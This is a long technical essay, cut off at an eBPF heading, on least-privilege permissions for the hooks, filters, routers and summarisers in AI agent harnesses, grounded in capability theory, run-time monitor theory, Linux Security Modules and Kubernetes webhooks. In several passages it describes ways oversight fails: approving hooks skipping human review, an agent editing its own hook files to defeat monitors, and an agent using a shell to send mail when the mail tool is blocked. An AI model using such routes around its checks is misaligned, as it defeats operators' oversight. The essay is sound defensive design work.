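# Least-privilege permissions for the hooks, filters and routers around an AI model

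## What surrounds the model, and what those parts can do

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act. The model only produces text. To answer a customer's email or fix a bug, it needs another program to send it a request, read the reply, carry out the actions specified in the reply, send back the result and repeat until the work is done. This surrounding software is the scaffolding. Many authors call it the harness, though usage varies. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what happens before the first prompt and "harness" for everything after it. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula agent = model + harness.

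The choice of harness can change a model's results a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a programming benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. With so few tasks solved, the exact ratio means little.

Scaffolding usually has a core program, the host, which loads components (other pieces of code), calls them at set moments and acts on what they return. A hook is code that the host runs when a named event occurs, such as just before the model uses a tool. A filter inspects text on its way to or from the model and may block or change it. A router chooses which model, provider or agent handles a request, and a summariser shortens the conversation when it grows too long. Frameworks often use the word middleware for components stacked around model and tool calls. Tools, such as a web search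 or a send-email function, are not components. Hosts usually limit what a tool may do, while a component often runs with all the host's permissions. Whether components should also have declared limits depends on what they do during a run.

### One turn of an agent

A hypothetical company uses an agent to answer customer email. The agent has a filter that redacts card numbers, a router that sends easy mail to a cheap model and hard mail to a stronger one, a hook that checks outgoing messages, and a history summariser. These components are common. LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, ships a redacting filter, a summariser and a fallback from one model to another. Its documentation also shows an agent that needs human approval to send email but not to read it.

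A customer writes that the company charged her twice. She asks for a refund and includes her card number. Under the company's standing instructions, the agent must not promise a refund until a manager has agreed.

Her email is the event that starts the turn. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) gives the sequence as pseudocode. The host waits in an endless loop for a message, a call from another service or a scheduled trigger, and a gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The redacting filter works on incoming text. LangChain's version can replace a card number with a label, mask most of its digits, hash it or refuse the message. By default it checks only what the user wrote, so a card number that comes back later from an order database would pass unless the developer had also turned on checks for returned data.

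The host then builds the prompt from the standing instruction, stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the email thread so far. Hooks can add text at this point. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) catalogues 30 design decisions drawn mainly from building one such program. Joshi requires everything the prompt states about the session to be true, "because the model acts on it". Joshi's own program broke this rule because its prompt included an instruction to use two tools that the request did not list.

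Next the router picks a model. If the provider is overloaded or the account has hit its limit, the host may switch to a backup. Joshi notes that the backup may come from another vendor, in which case the customer's email goes to a different company.

The model replies with text or with a structured request to run a tool. Here it requests an order lookup and then an email. The host reads and checks each request, and hooks run before the host carries it out. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, a coding agent, lists four answers a hook can give at this point: allow, deny, ask the user, or defer the call until later. The hook can also replace the call's arguments. If several hooks disagree, the order of precedence is deny, defer, ask, then allow. The email company's hook compares the recipient with a list of permitted addresses. Nylas, which sells email interfaces to developers, recommends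 such a list with refusal as the default, plus hourly and daily caps on messages.

After the tool runs, the host appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A component can alter the result before the model reads it.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so long conversations need shortening. All five coding agents compared in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) do this, and *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes one that can use a separate summarising agent on a cheaper model. Joshi found one program that summarises at half the model's limit and another that does so at 85%. Some agents shorten the history between turns, and others do it during a turn.

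The turn ends when the model has nothing more to run, when it reaches a step limit or spending cap, when something fails, or when a person presses Stop. A component can also end the turn early or extend it. For example, a Claude Code hook that fires when the model finishes can send it back to work.

### The eight control-flow powers

Everything the components did in that turn falls under eight powers over the agent's run.

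| Control-flow power | What the component can do | Example in the email agent |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Observe | See what passes and change nothing | A logger records how long each reply took |
| Add context | Put extra text in front of the model | A hook adds that the customer has a premium contract |
| Rewrite | Change text or tool arguments on the way through | The filter replaces a card number with a label |
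| Deny | Stop an action | The mail hook blocks a message to an unlisted address |
| Approve | Let an action through that would otherwise wait for a person | A hook releases routine replies without asking anyone |
| Redirect | Jump to another step, repeat one, or end the run | A component ends the run when a customer threatens to sue |
| Route | Choose the model, provider or agent | The router sends a billing dispute to the stronger model |
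| Extend | Add or change other components | A start-up hook installs a second filter |

One interface can offer nearly all of these powers. Claude Code's hooks have seven of them in some form. A hook can block a requested switch of the session's own model but cannot pick the replacement.

Resource access is a separate matter, covering what a component can reach outside the run: files, the network, credentials and shell commands. A hook that uploads timing statistics needs network access but no power beyond observing. A filter that takes in text and returns it redacted needs none of these resources.

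A component that touches no file can still settle what the agent does. Suppose the company wants a person to look at every message about money. A component with the power to approve could return "allow" for the refund email, so that nobody sees the prompt and the host sends the message with its own credentials. A summariser could also cause an improper refund by leaving the line about the manager out of its paraphrase of a long thread. The model would no longer have that rule in its context and would promise the refund. Its email would be well formed and addressed to a genuine customer, so it would contain nothing for the mail hook to block. A sandbox that cut either component off from files and the network would not prevent the harm, which comes from what the component returns to the host.

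A hook can accidentally turn a user's refusal into consent. Anthropic documents an event that fires after a user responds to a tool server's request to fill in a form. A hook on that event might be meant only to add the company's domain to a username. But the event also fires when the user declines, and the hook's response replaces the user's. If the hook returns "accept" without checking what the user chose, it overrides the refusal.

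Other rules can limit the power to approve. In Claude Code, a hook that returns "allow" skips the usual permission prompt, but the operator's own deny and ask rules still apply, so the damage from a bad approval depends on whether anyone wrote such a rule.

Resource access can also give a hook control-flow power. Claude Code reads its list of hooks from settings files and normally picks up edits while it runs. A hook that can write to those files can therefore add another hook, even if its own responses have never changed what the host does. Limiting only one of these two kinds of power leaves a way around the limit.

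### What the four components need, and what they get

Unless something limits it, a component has the same access as the environment it runs in. Access that code has only because of where it runs is called ambient authority. LangChain states that middleware "is not a separate runtime" and that its hooks run inside the agent's own compiled program. Anthropic warns that command hooks run with the user's full permissions and can delete any file the user could. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) adds that programs started by the host inherit cloud keys and model keys unless the host removes them.

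The table below shows what each component of the email agent needs. Without limits, all four would have all eight powers and full access to the host's resources, so the last column gives only one consequence of that for each component.

| Component | Powers the job needs | Resource access the job needs | One thing it could also do |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Redacting filter | Rewrite, on incoming text | None | Send the card numbers it finds to an outside server |
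| Model router | Observe, route | None, if the host makes the call | Rewrite the standing instruction before the model sees it |
| Outgoing-mail hook | Observe, deny | Read the address list, keep a count of messages | Approve a message that should wait for a manager |
| History summariser | Rewrite, on old messages | A model to write the summary | Install a component that outlives the conversation |

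The first three have narrow jobs, and the company would lose nothing by removing their other permissions. The summariser is harder to restrict because its job is to rewrite the whole history, and permission to do that also allows the omission that lost the refund rule. Joshi's answer is to give the host a duty, which limiting a component's powers would not do. After every summary, the host restores the standing rules from their original source and the user's typed messages word for word, up to a size limit.

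### Limits on tools, and the case for limits on components

Hosts already limit tools in several ways. Each tool comes with a schema, a machine-readable description of its name and arguments. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), the model sees these definitions and emits a structured call, which the host executes. An allow list can restrict an agent to certain tools, an approval prompt requires a person to approve the use of risky ones, and a sandbox restricts what a command can reach once it runs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists permission checks, policy rules and argument validation among the things a host may apply before a tool runs. Such limits are needed because so many tools are available. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public repositories that follow the Model Context Protocol,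 a common standard for connecting tools to models.

These measures follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Agent builders already invoke it for the agent as a whole. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), for instance, each working loop of a coding agent gets the minimum authority intended for its phase and has no access to database migrations or payment logic.

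Hosts often use hooks to enforce limits on tools, which makes the lack of limits on the hooks themselves more awkward. Under least privilege, a component would provide a machine-readable declaration before it runs, listing the powers and access it needs. The host or the user would grant some or all of them, and the host would refuse anything not granted.

The argument for least privilege starts from who writes the components. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, describe hooks as a layer that cuts across the agent's context, loop, stored state and tools. The host runs hooks under its own privileges without the model deciding to run them, and they can arrive inside third-party plugins. When a Claude Code user enables a plugin, its hooks merge with the user's own. A skill, a packaged set of instructions for a task, can register hooks that stay active for the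 rest of the session, even if the model invoked the skill. Joshi draws a trust boundary at this point and treats hooks and other extensions as files that someone else can write. On this view, components are privileged code from many authors, and it makes little sense to limit a calendar tool while a stranger's hook can approve that tool's calls.

The argument against permission declarations is that operators install these components themselves. A LangChain developer passes each piece of middleware to the agent by name in their own source code. Anthropic describes hooks as user-defined, and a company's administrators can block nearly all hooks except those they manage. If a component is the operator's own trusted code, the operator would be writing the declaration for themselves and would have one more file to maintain. An attacker who can edit the component can probably edit the declaration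 too. Many components are also guards, and a mistake in a guard's declaration could stop it from loading and leave the system without its protection. *SemaClaw* (2026) makes a similar distinction among tools, sending calls to outside tools through an approval gate but requiring no approval for the system's built-in tool servers.

The case for limiting a hook's permissions depends largely on what kind of thing a hook is. Pirch and colleagues compare the agent's runtime to an operating-system kernel and the model to an untrusted user. Their table matches tools to system calls and skills to programs, but has no row for hooks. If a hook is part of the kernel, the operator has to trust it anyway. If it is closer to a downloaded program, the usual reasons for limiting programs apply. Real installations mix the two, with hooks from the company, the project and several plugins active in the same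 run. Hooks can also cause harm without a hostile author, as when a missing check let one turn a declined form into an accepted one.

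## What security theory says about limiting a component

Operating-system designers dealt with helper code that had more privileges than it needed long before AI agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) justify least privilege mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. They add that it makes audits easier, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. Both reasons apply even to a hook the operator wrote, so they partly answer the objection that operators don't need to restrict their own code.

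Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, implies that a declaration should start from no access and list what is permitted. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon notice, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. But a faulty declaration can also keep a guard from loading, so the host has to stop the run when a required guard is missing.

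### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

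The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence. The compiler then ran with authority from two sources, the licence and the user who had started it, and had no way to specify which one a particular write relied on. Checking for forbidden file names would not have worked well, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

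An agent's components can fail in the same way. Suppose the email company's summariser saves each thread in a file named after the subject line, and the folder also holds the mail hook's list of permitted addresses. A customer who chose the right subject line could overwrite that list. The summariser needs to write to the folder, and customers are entitled to choose their subject lines, but the damage comes from using the company's permission to write to a file the customer named. Ambient authority makes this mistake easy because the code never has to specify which permission it is using.

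### Capabilities and manifests

Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" proving that its holder may use the object it names. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. The compiler would use one or the other for each write. A user with no right to change the bills could not give the compiler a capability for them.

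Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) extends the idea from files to all the objects in a program. A reference to an object combines the object's identity, permission to use it and the means of using it, which other systems keep separate. In an operating system built this way, the kernel keeps a protected list of each program's references, and the program picks one by its number. Miller finds these access controls in Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor, an early design for running many users' programs on one machine.

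Under Miller's rules, an object can get a reference in only four ways. It can have the reference when the system starts, create the target itself, receive the reference when it is created, or get it in a message from another object that already has it. Tracing these references therefore shows what a piece of code might reach.

The tracing fails if code can reach something just by knowing its name. Miller calls names "magic names" when the system connects them to a source of power that whoever loaded the code did not supply. Java fell short of Miller's model because some built-in class names always worked, and some of those classes gave real access. Ordinary Python has the same weakness, because middleware can import the standard module for files and processes without receiving anything from the host.

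A manifest is a written request for access, while a capability gives a component the means to act. If a component has ambient authority, it can open a network connection even when its manifest lists no network access. To make the manifest binding, the host has to start the component with only the references it has granted and no other way to reach anything outside itself.

The fault that Hardy described can also remain when a component has a manifest. The summariser's manifest might list permission to write to the shared folder, and the host might check every write against it. The customer's subject line would still direct the write to the address list, and the check would pass. If the host instead created one new file per thread and gave the summariser a reference to that file, the customer's text could not redirect the write.

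Control-flow powers fit the same scheme, though components exercise most of them through their return values. If the host only accepts replies from the mail hook in a format with no "allow" option for overriding a prompt, nothing the hook returns can release a message.

### Weakening and withdrawing access

A plain capability gives full and permanent access to its object, which is often more than the job needs. Programmers can weaken that access (attenuation) or take it back (revocation) by putting a small piece of code between the holder and the object. Miller illustrates this with the caretaker pattern, from Redell's work in 1974. Alice holds a reference to Carol and wants Bob to use Carol for a while. She creates a forwarder and a switch, gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch. The forwarder passes Bob's messages to Carol only while the switch is on, so Alice can end his access by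 turning it off. A different forwarder could attenuate his access by passing only certain kinds of message.

The caretaker works only if Carol never sends Bob a direct reference to herself. If Alice cannot count on that, she can use what Miller calls a membrane, which wraps every reference that passes through it in either direction and lets her disable them all at once.

The email company's host could give the summariser a forwarder to the cheap model instead of the model account's key. The forwarder would accept only summarising requests, enforce a spending cap and stop working when the turn ends. Any task the summariser left running in the background could then no longer use the forwarder to call the model.

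### Permission and authority

Attenuation makes it harder to tell who can do what. Miller distinguishes permission, which is direct access to an object, from authority, which includes every effect a program can cause through others. In Miller's example, Bob doesn't have permission to write to a system's password file, but Alice does, and she writes whatever Bob asks. Bob therefore has authority over the file, although no list of his permissions would show this.

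Miller calls reviews of permissions alone "unsafe" because they can miss indirect routes. Good security practice even makes these reviews less informative. For example, Miller discusses a proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use Carol. If Alice had prudently given Bob a forwarder instead of direct access to Carol, the list would omit him, even though his messages still reach Carol.

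Nobody can compute a program's exact authority in general, since it depends on how all the other programs behave, but a reviewer can calculate an upper bound. The crudest bound assumes that every program does everything its links allow. A reviewer who relies on it will never miss a danger, but will reject many harmless arrangements. A tighter bound uses the known behaviour of a few trusted parts, such as the forwarders.

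Even the tighter bound can be uncomfortably wide for an agent. The model acts on what it reads, so a summariser that rewrites the history may influence how the model uses every tool it can call. A manifest that lists "rewrite" and no file access would describe the summariser's permissions accurately but would be a poor guide to its authority. Miller notes that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle could mean either least permission or least authority, and finds an "enormous difference" between the two.

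### What a run-time monitor can enforce

Many components are there to police the agent, so it matters which rules a component of this kind can enforce at all. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and end it just before a step that would break a policy. Such a monitor has no information about the program's future or about what it might have done in other runs. A policy it can enforce must meet three conditions:

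- The policy applies to each run separately. A set of runs complies exactly when every run in it complies.
- Violations are permanent. If a partial run *t* breaks the policy, so does every longer run that begins with *t*.
- Violations appear in finite time. If a run *s* breaks the policy, then for some number *i* its first *i* steps already break it.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which rule out some definite bad event. A monitor that works by halting the program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, it cannot enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after the program stops.

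Schneider's simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in one state, moves to a second when the program reads a file, and from then on refuses any send. The email company could use the same design to forbid outside mail once the agent has opened card records. Schneider warns that the monitor enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending. An agent with a shell can send mail without the mail tool, so a hook attached only to that tool would miss it.

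A halting monitor cannot enforce exactly the rule that secrets must not leak, because whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have output in other runs. It can only enforce a stricter rule. It also cannot guarantee that something good happens. In Schneider's example of an online sale, a monitor can prevent a paid seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller may stop without delivering it. Likewise, a hook can block a refund until a manager agrees, but it cannot make the agent send the refund afterwards.

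*More Enforceable Security Policies* defines monitors that can do more than halt a program. They can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions of their own, and the paper proves that these monitors can enforce all of Schneider's policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker call a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions an edit automaton.

Suppose the agent must record each refund in the ledger and email the customer, or else do neither. A ledger entry with no email breaks the rule, but a later email repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to block the first step of every refund. An edit automaton can hold back the ledger entry until the agent tries to send the email, and then carry out both. Rules that a run may break temporarily, as long as it keeps returning to compliance, are called renewal properties,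 and edit automata can enforce some of them. Holding actions back does not always work in an agent, because the model often needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

| What the monitor can do | What it can enforce | Closest control-flow power |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Halt the run | Most practical safety properties, but no other kind of policy | Redirect, used only to end the run |
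| Suppress an action | At least the same policies, if it can also halt | Deny |
| Insert an action | At least the same policies, if it can also halt | Redirect, used to repeat or add a step |
| Edit (suppress and insert) | The same policies and some renewal properties | Rewrite |

In an agent, "deny" usually means blocking one action, after which the model can try something else. Schneider also considered this case. A monitor that can either end the program or report the violation to it enforces the same policies as one that always ends it, but a monitor that must always let the program continue enforces fewer. For example, if refused calls count as steps, a hook must be able to end the run to hold an agent to a limit of 20 steps.

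Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. A hook can prevent a message from being sent only if it runs before the mail tool does; if it runs afterwards, it can only report the message. Either way, the monitored program must not be able to change the monitor's state, or it can defeat the monitor. A coding agent that can edit its own hook files can defeat them in this way.

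### Combining several decisions

When several of Schneider's monitors watch the same program, a run is rejected if any one of them rejects it, so the run must satisfy every monitor's policy. Schneider's monitors can only accept or reject a run, but the reasoning extends to a host that can also ask a person.

Put the three decisions in order of strictness: allow < ask < deny. Let *h* be the host's own decision about a request and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the components' decisions. The host takes the strictest:

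*result* = max(*h*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ)

A maximum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the components can run in any order. It is also never smaller than any of its terms, so the result is never looser than *h*. Components combined in this way are restrict-only, meaning that adding another one either leaves the result unchanged or makes it stricter. A component may still return "allow", but this means only that it adds no restriction.

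Suppose the host's rule for a refund email is "ask". The address hook returns "allow" because the customer is on the list, and a hook that caps hourly messages returns "deny" because the agent has reached its limit. The result is "deny", the strictest of the three, whichever order the hooks run in. An hour later the cap hook returns "allow" and the result is "ask", because the address hook's approval can't remove the need for a person to approve the email. The same rule works with more than three levels, as in Claude Code's order of precedence, which also includes "defer".

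The derivation assumes that every component receives the same request and decides without using another's answer. A host that stops at the first "deny" can break this assumption. If the address hook runs first and blocks a message, the cap hook never runs, so it doesn't count the attempt. The decision on this message is still right, but the decision on a later one may depend on which hook ran first. The host also has to decide how to treat a missing answer when a component crashes. Treating it as "deny" keeps the component's protection, while treating it as "allow" falls back on the host's own rule.

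### How approvals and rewrites break the result

An approving component can turn "ask" into "allow", which a maximum cannot do. Suppose the email company's host asks a person about every message, an approver releases routine replies, and a money hook returns "ask" for any message that mentions a payment. Each component receives the decision so far and may change it. The approver treats a short reply about a refund as routine.

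| Order | Host's decision | After the first component | After the second component |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Money hook, then approver | Ask | Ask | Allow |
| Approver, then money hook | Ask | Allow | Ask |

The same two components send the message unseen in one order and hold it for a person in the other.

Claude Code takes the strictest answer among its hooks, so their order does not matter. But adding a hook can still loosen the outcome, because a lone hook's "allow" skips the usual prompt. A component's declaration therefore needs to list the power to approve separately from the power to object. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege adds a further safeguard by requiring two keys, held by different parties, for an action. A host could apply it by letting an approval take effect only if a separate operator rule also permits it.

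Rewriting a request causes a different problem, because a decision applies only to the request that was checked. Suppose the mail hook checks a message to a listed customer and returns "allow". A formatting component then copies in an outside partner. The hook hasn't checked this new version, so the host has to run the check again before sending it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access. They were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since someone's authority may have changed. Their concern was changes in authority, but an earlier result is also unreliable when the request has changed.

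Rechecking the request after every rewrite may never finish if two components keep undoing each other's changes. A simpler design runs all the rewriters once, in a fixed order, and then freezes the request. The restrict-only components check the frozen version, a person reads it if necessary, and the host sends exactly that version. Approval covers only the text the person read, so no component may alter that text afterwards.

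The order of the rewriters still matters. If one component appends an earlier thread containing a card number, the redacting filter removes the number only if it runs afterward. The host can't resolve differences between free-text rewrites by taking the strictest, but it can for some structured arguments. If two components each lower the maximum refund, the host can use the lower figure, and if two remove recipients, it can keep only those that both left in. A component limited to such changes restricts the agent much as a denying one does. Deleting words from a sentence may not restrict the agent, because removing "not" can reverse the meaning.

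### Steering an agent by selective denial

A component that can only deny cannot make the host permit a forbidden action, but it can still influence which permitted action the agent takes. If it denies every option but one, it has in effect picked the outcome. Suppose the agent has three ways to deal with a double charge: refund the money, offer store credit or transfer the case to a person. A hook that denies refunds and transfers leaves only store credit, even though each refusal makes the host's decision stricter, as the rule allows.

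Refusals can steer agents more than they can steer the programs in Schneider's basic model, which simply stop when a monitor rejects a step. A model that receives a refusal looks for another way to finish the task, and the wording of the refusal can steer it further. For example, "Refunds are unavailable, so offer credit" blocks an action and also gives the model an instruction. A component that writes its own explanations can therefore add context as well as deny actions. A host could withhold that extra power by replacing the explanation with one of a few fixed messages.

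A stricter policy still enforces the original one, but as Schneider points out, it may also forbid runs that the original allowed. At the extreme, it forbids every run. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside the theft and alteration of information. Adding a second restrict-only component cannot restore those runs, because it can only add refusals.

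The harm a component can do by selectively denying actions depends on what else the host permits. If every remaining option is acceptable, the company loses some choice and perhaps some customers. But if the host also permits a shell command that can send unchecked mail, refusing the ordinary mail tool may lead the agent to use that command instead. A declaration can reduce the risk by naming the actions that a component may deny. For example, the outgoing-mail hook has no reason to block transfers to a person, and a host that ignored such refusals would keep those transfers available. The hook could still show bias within its proper area, such as by blocking mail to one customer and not another, so the operator would also need a record of refusals to look for patterns.

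### Influence through someone else's approval

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's access to it. A review that checks permissions one at a time may find nothing wrong with either agent. Parisel calls this influence gatekeeping and proposes a way to look for it across a whole system.

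The method places a company's resources on a tree, with departments as branches. Two actions are far apart if their nearest shared branch is close to the root. To calculate the distance, the method multiplies 2 to the power −(2*D* + 1), where *D* is the depth of that branch, by a factor between 1 and 2 for the sensitivity of the resources. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The method records a link when the greatest distance between the two agents' relevant actions reaches a threshold the company sets. It then looks for places where a chain of influence connects to a power to approve.

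In one of Parisel's invented cases, a requesting agent writes a market-risk report in the finance department and puts evidence in a review queue. A deciding agent reads the queue and also has access to a deployment policy in engineering. Finance and engineering share a branch at depth 1, and the sensitivity factor is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. This exactly equals the threshold, so the method records a link. Both agents are well within the separate limit of 0.5 on one agent's reach. But the deciding agent's approval unlocks a release that the requesting agent can read. The requesting agent can therefore influence a decision about its own access, which Parisel classes as decision manipulation.

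The email agent could contain a similar loop. Suppose the approver judges whether a reply is routine by reading the summariser's account of the thread. If the summary omits the refund, the approver may release a message that should have waited for a manager. The summariser's declaration lists only "rewrite" and the approver's lists only "approve", so a reviewer has to check which components write the text that the approver reads. Having the approver read the original messages would break the loop.

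Parisel's method is a screening tool, supported by one constructed example and no experiments. It depends on an accurate description of the company's resources and approval rules, and it does not represent time or the order of events, so it may flag chains that could never happen or miss real ones. Its sensitivity labels cover only the secrecy and integrity of information. Parisel leaves availability to later work, so the method does not measure the harm a component can do by refusing.

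## Kernel and cluster hooks that may only restrict

Linux and Kubernetes both let other people's code take part in security decisions, and both mostly limit that code to refusing requests. Like the designer of an agent's host, their designers had to decide what a hook may return and what should happen when it breaks.

### Linux Security Modules

In 2001 the US National Security Agency showed Linux kernel developers SELinux, its system of stricter access controls. Other projects had rival designs, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, favoured a general interface that would accept any of them as a loadable module. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting interface, usually called LSM.

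An LSM hook runs inside the kernel just before an operation. When a program opens a file, the kernel looks the file up, checks for errors and applies its ordinary permission rules. If those rules deny access, the program gets an error and the kernel never calls the module. If they allow it, the module's hook can let the operation proceed or stop it with an error code, so at this kind of hook the module can only restrict access.

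The hook's position also determines what the module checks. Earlier modules often intercepted system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. A module might check a file name at that point, but the name could come to refer to a different file before the kernel used it. An LSM hook instead receives the kernel's record of the file that the kernel is about to open.

Some hooks can't even block an operation. When a program creates a directory, one hook runs beforehand and may block the creation. A second runs afterwards so that the module can label the new directory, and nothing it returns affects the outcome.

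The main exception concerns the superuser, the Unix account that can override most rules. Linux had already split the superuser's power into pieces that a program could hold separately. (Linux calls these pieces capabilities, but they are not the unforgeable references that Miller describes.) Torvalds wanted the logic for handling these pieces to become an optional module. Its purpose is to grant access that the ordinary rules refuse, so LSM lets a module decide whether a program holds a given piece. The kernel already checked this in more than 500 places, and LSM lets modules approve access only at those checks.

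SGI, a computer maker, proposed going further with "authoritative" hooks, which could overturn the kernel's decision in either direction. Cowan (2001), in *Authoritative Hooks*, turned the patch down for LSM's first version because it changed more of the kernel, made modules more likely to accidentally undermine the kernel's own rules, and made LSM itself more likely to introduce a bug. Wright and colleagues explain that the change would have been so large because the kernel stops checking as soon as it finds a reason to refuse, so hooks that could reverse those refusals would have to go in many more places. Of Cowan's three reasons, only the risk of a module undermining the kernel's rules concerns the danger of letting a hook approve. The other two concern the problems of altering a large existing program, which matter less to someone designing a new agent host.

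The decision made LSM less useful to SGI, which wanted to use it for access control lists. These can give a named user access that the ordinary file settings would deny. SGI also wanted audit logs, but a module can't log an attempt that the kernel refused before calling it. Casey Schaufler, a manager at SGI, wrote that there were significant arguments that restrictive LSM was worse for the company's purposes than no LSM.

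Two decades later, Schaufler argued on the Linux news site LWN that authoritative hooks, unlike restrictive ones, would have made it impossible to run several modules together, because one might grant access and another deny it (cschaufler, 2022, *Authoritative hooks*). Another reader replied that Windows and Amazon's cloud service let any denial win. Schaufler answered that Linux already does this and calls it "bail on fail", but that the rule gives a module no way to grant access. The 2002 design was looser and let the first module loaded control whether the others were consulted and how their answers were combined.

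LSM restricts a module's answers, but the module still runs with full access to the kernel's memory, so a malicious one could change the permission data directly and grant any access. Wright and colleagues accept this and call further checks on modules "superfluous", because an administrator who loads a security module has already decided to trust the people who wrote it. The interface therefore protects only against mistakes, which may be enough for a hook that the email company wrote itself but not for one from a stranger's plugin.

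### Kubernetes admission control

Kubernetes runs software across a cluster of machines. People and programs change the cluster by sending structured requests to a central API server, for example to start three copies of a website. After the server confirms that the sender has permission, it can call admission webhooks, which are separate programs it contacts over the network.

Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two kinds of admission webhook. Mutating webhooks run first and can refuse a request or return a list of edits to its fields. The API server applies the edits, checks that the result is well formed, and then calls the validating webhooks, which can refuse the request but can't change it. A rule that must hold for the final version of a request therefore belongs in a validating webhook.

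Mutating webhooks can interfere with one another. One component might specify how machines should fetch the image for every container (a packaged program) in a request. If a later webhook adds another container, the new container lacks that setting. To fix this, Kubernetes' design document *KEP-492* proposed rerunning mutating components after a change. The API server now reruns its built-in mutating components whenever a webhook modifies the request, and a webhook can opt in to being called again.

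If a rerun changes the request again, the server is not guaranteed to start another round, so two webhooks that keep undoing each other's changes can't hold up a request forever. As a result, only webhooks in the validating phase are guaranteed to see the final version of the request. Webhooks that may run twice must be idempotent, meaning that a second run on the same request does no harm. For instance, a webhook that adds a logging container must first check whether one is already there.

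#### Failing open or closed

If a webhook crashes or exceeds its time limit (10 seconds by default, 30 at most), the server follows a setting the operator chose in advance. Under `Fail`, the default, it refuses the request (failing closed). Under `Ignore`, it carries on without the webhook's answer (failing open).

Failing open lets an attacker get past a guard by crashing or overloading it, and some agent hooks have failed open too. Failing closed prevents this but makes the cluster depend on the guard's reliability. *Admission Controllers and Webhooks*, a guide for administrators, warns that a misconfigured webhook can halt cluster operations. The broken webhook may also block the request that would repair it. To avoid this, one example in the Kubernetes documentation exempts users who hold a special "breakglass" permission.

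Kubernetes lets operators set the failure policy for each webhook, so they can weigh the harm that losing each one would cause. The email company could fail closed on the hook that checks recipients, since delaying a reply does less harm than sending a customer's details to a stranger. It could fail open on a logger that only records response times.

#### What a webhook can miss, and what it can hide

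The API server calls a webhook only for requests that match the webhook's rules. An operator can make the rules depend on an object's labels, but users can often set those labels themselves and so avoid the check. Kubernetes recommends label matching only for webhooks that users may choose to skip. The same kind of object can also be available through several versions of the interface. A webhook that matched only one version would miss changes made through another, so by default the server also sends it equivalent requests. It was similarly difficult to make Schneider's monitor cover every way of sending a message.

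Each webhook must also declare whether calling it changes anything outside the request. If the declaration doesn't rule out such changes during a trial run, the server fails the trial request instead of calling the webhook. But the server cannot verify the declaration, because the webhook is a separate program with its own network access.

The server logs which mutating webhook changed a request and, at a more detailed setting, exactly what it changed. It also counts each webhook's refusals and separates deliberate refusals from those caused by failures. An agent's operator would need similar records to spot selective denial.

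#### Replacing webhooks with declarative policies

Many rules are too simple to justify a separate program. GoLinuxCloud's *Mutating and Validating Admission Webhooks in Operators* gives the example that a service marked "high availability" must have at least three copies. Since version 1.30, Kubernetes has offered a stable way to write such validating rules as short expressions that the API server evaluates itself.

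This removes most of what could go wrong with a webhook, because there is no network call to time out and no outside program that could copy requests or change other systems. The expression works on data that the server supplies, and its result decides only whether the request passes. Browser makers took a similar step with extensions that block web requests.

The operator gives up some flexibility. A rule that depends on an outside service, such as a scanner that looks for known flaws in a program, still needs a webhook. An expression can also be wrong or fail to evaluate, so the operator must still choose between failing open and failing closed. But the email company's recipient check would fit this form well, because the host itself could compare the address with the permitted list. The company would then have one less piece of privileged code to trust.

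### eBPF: a contract for each type of program

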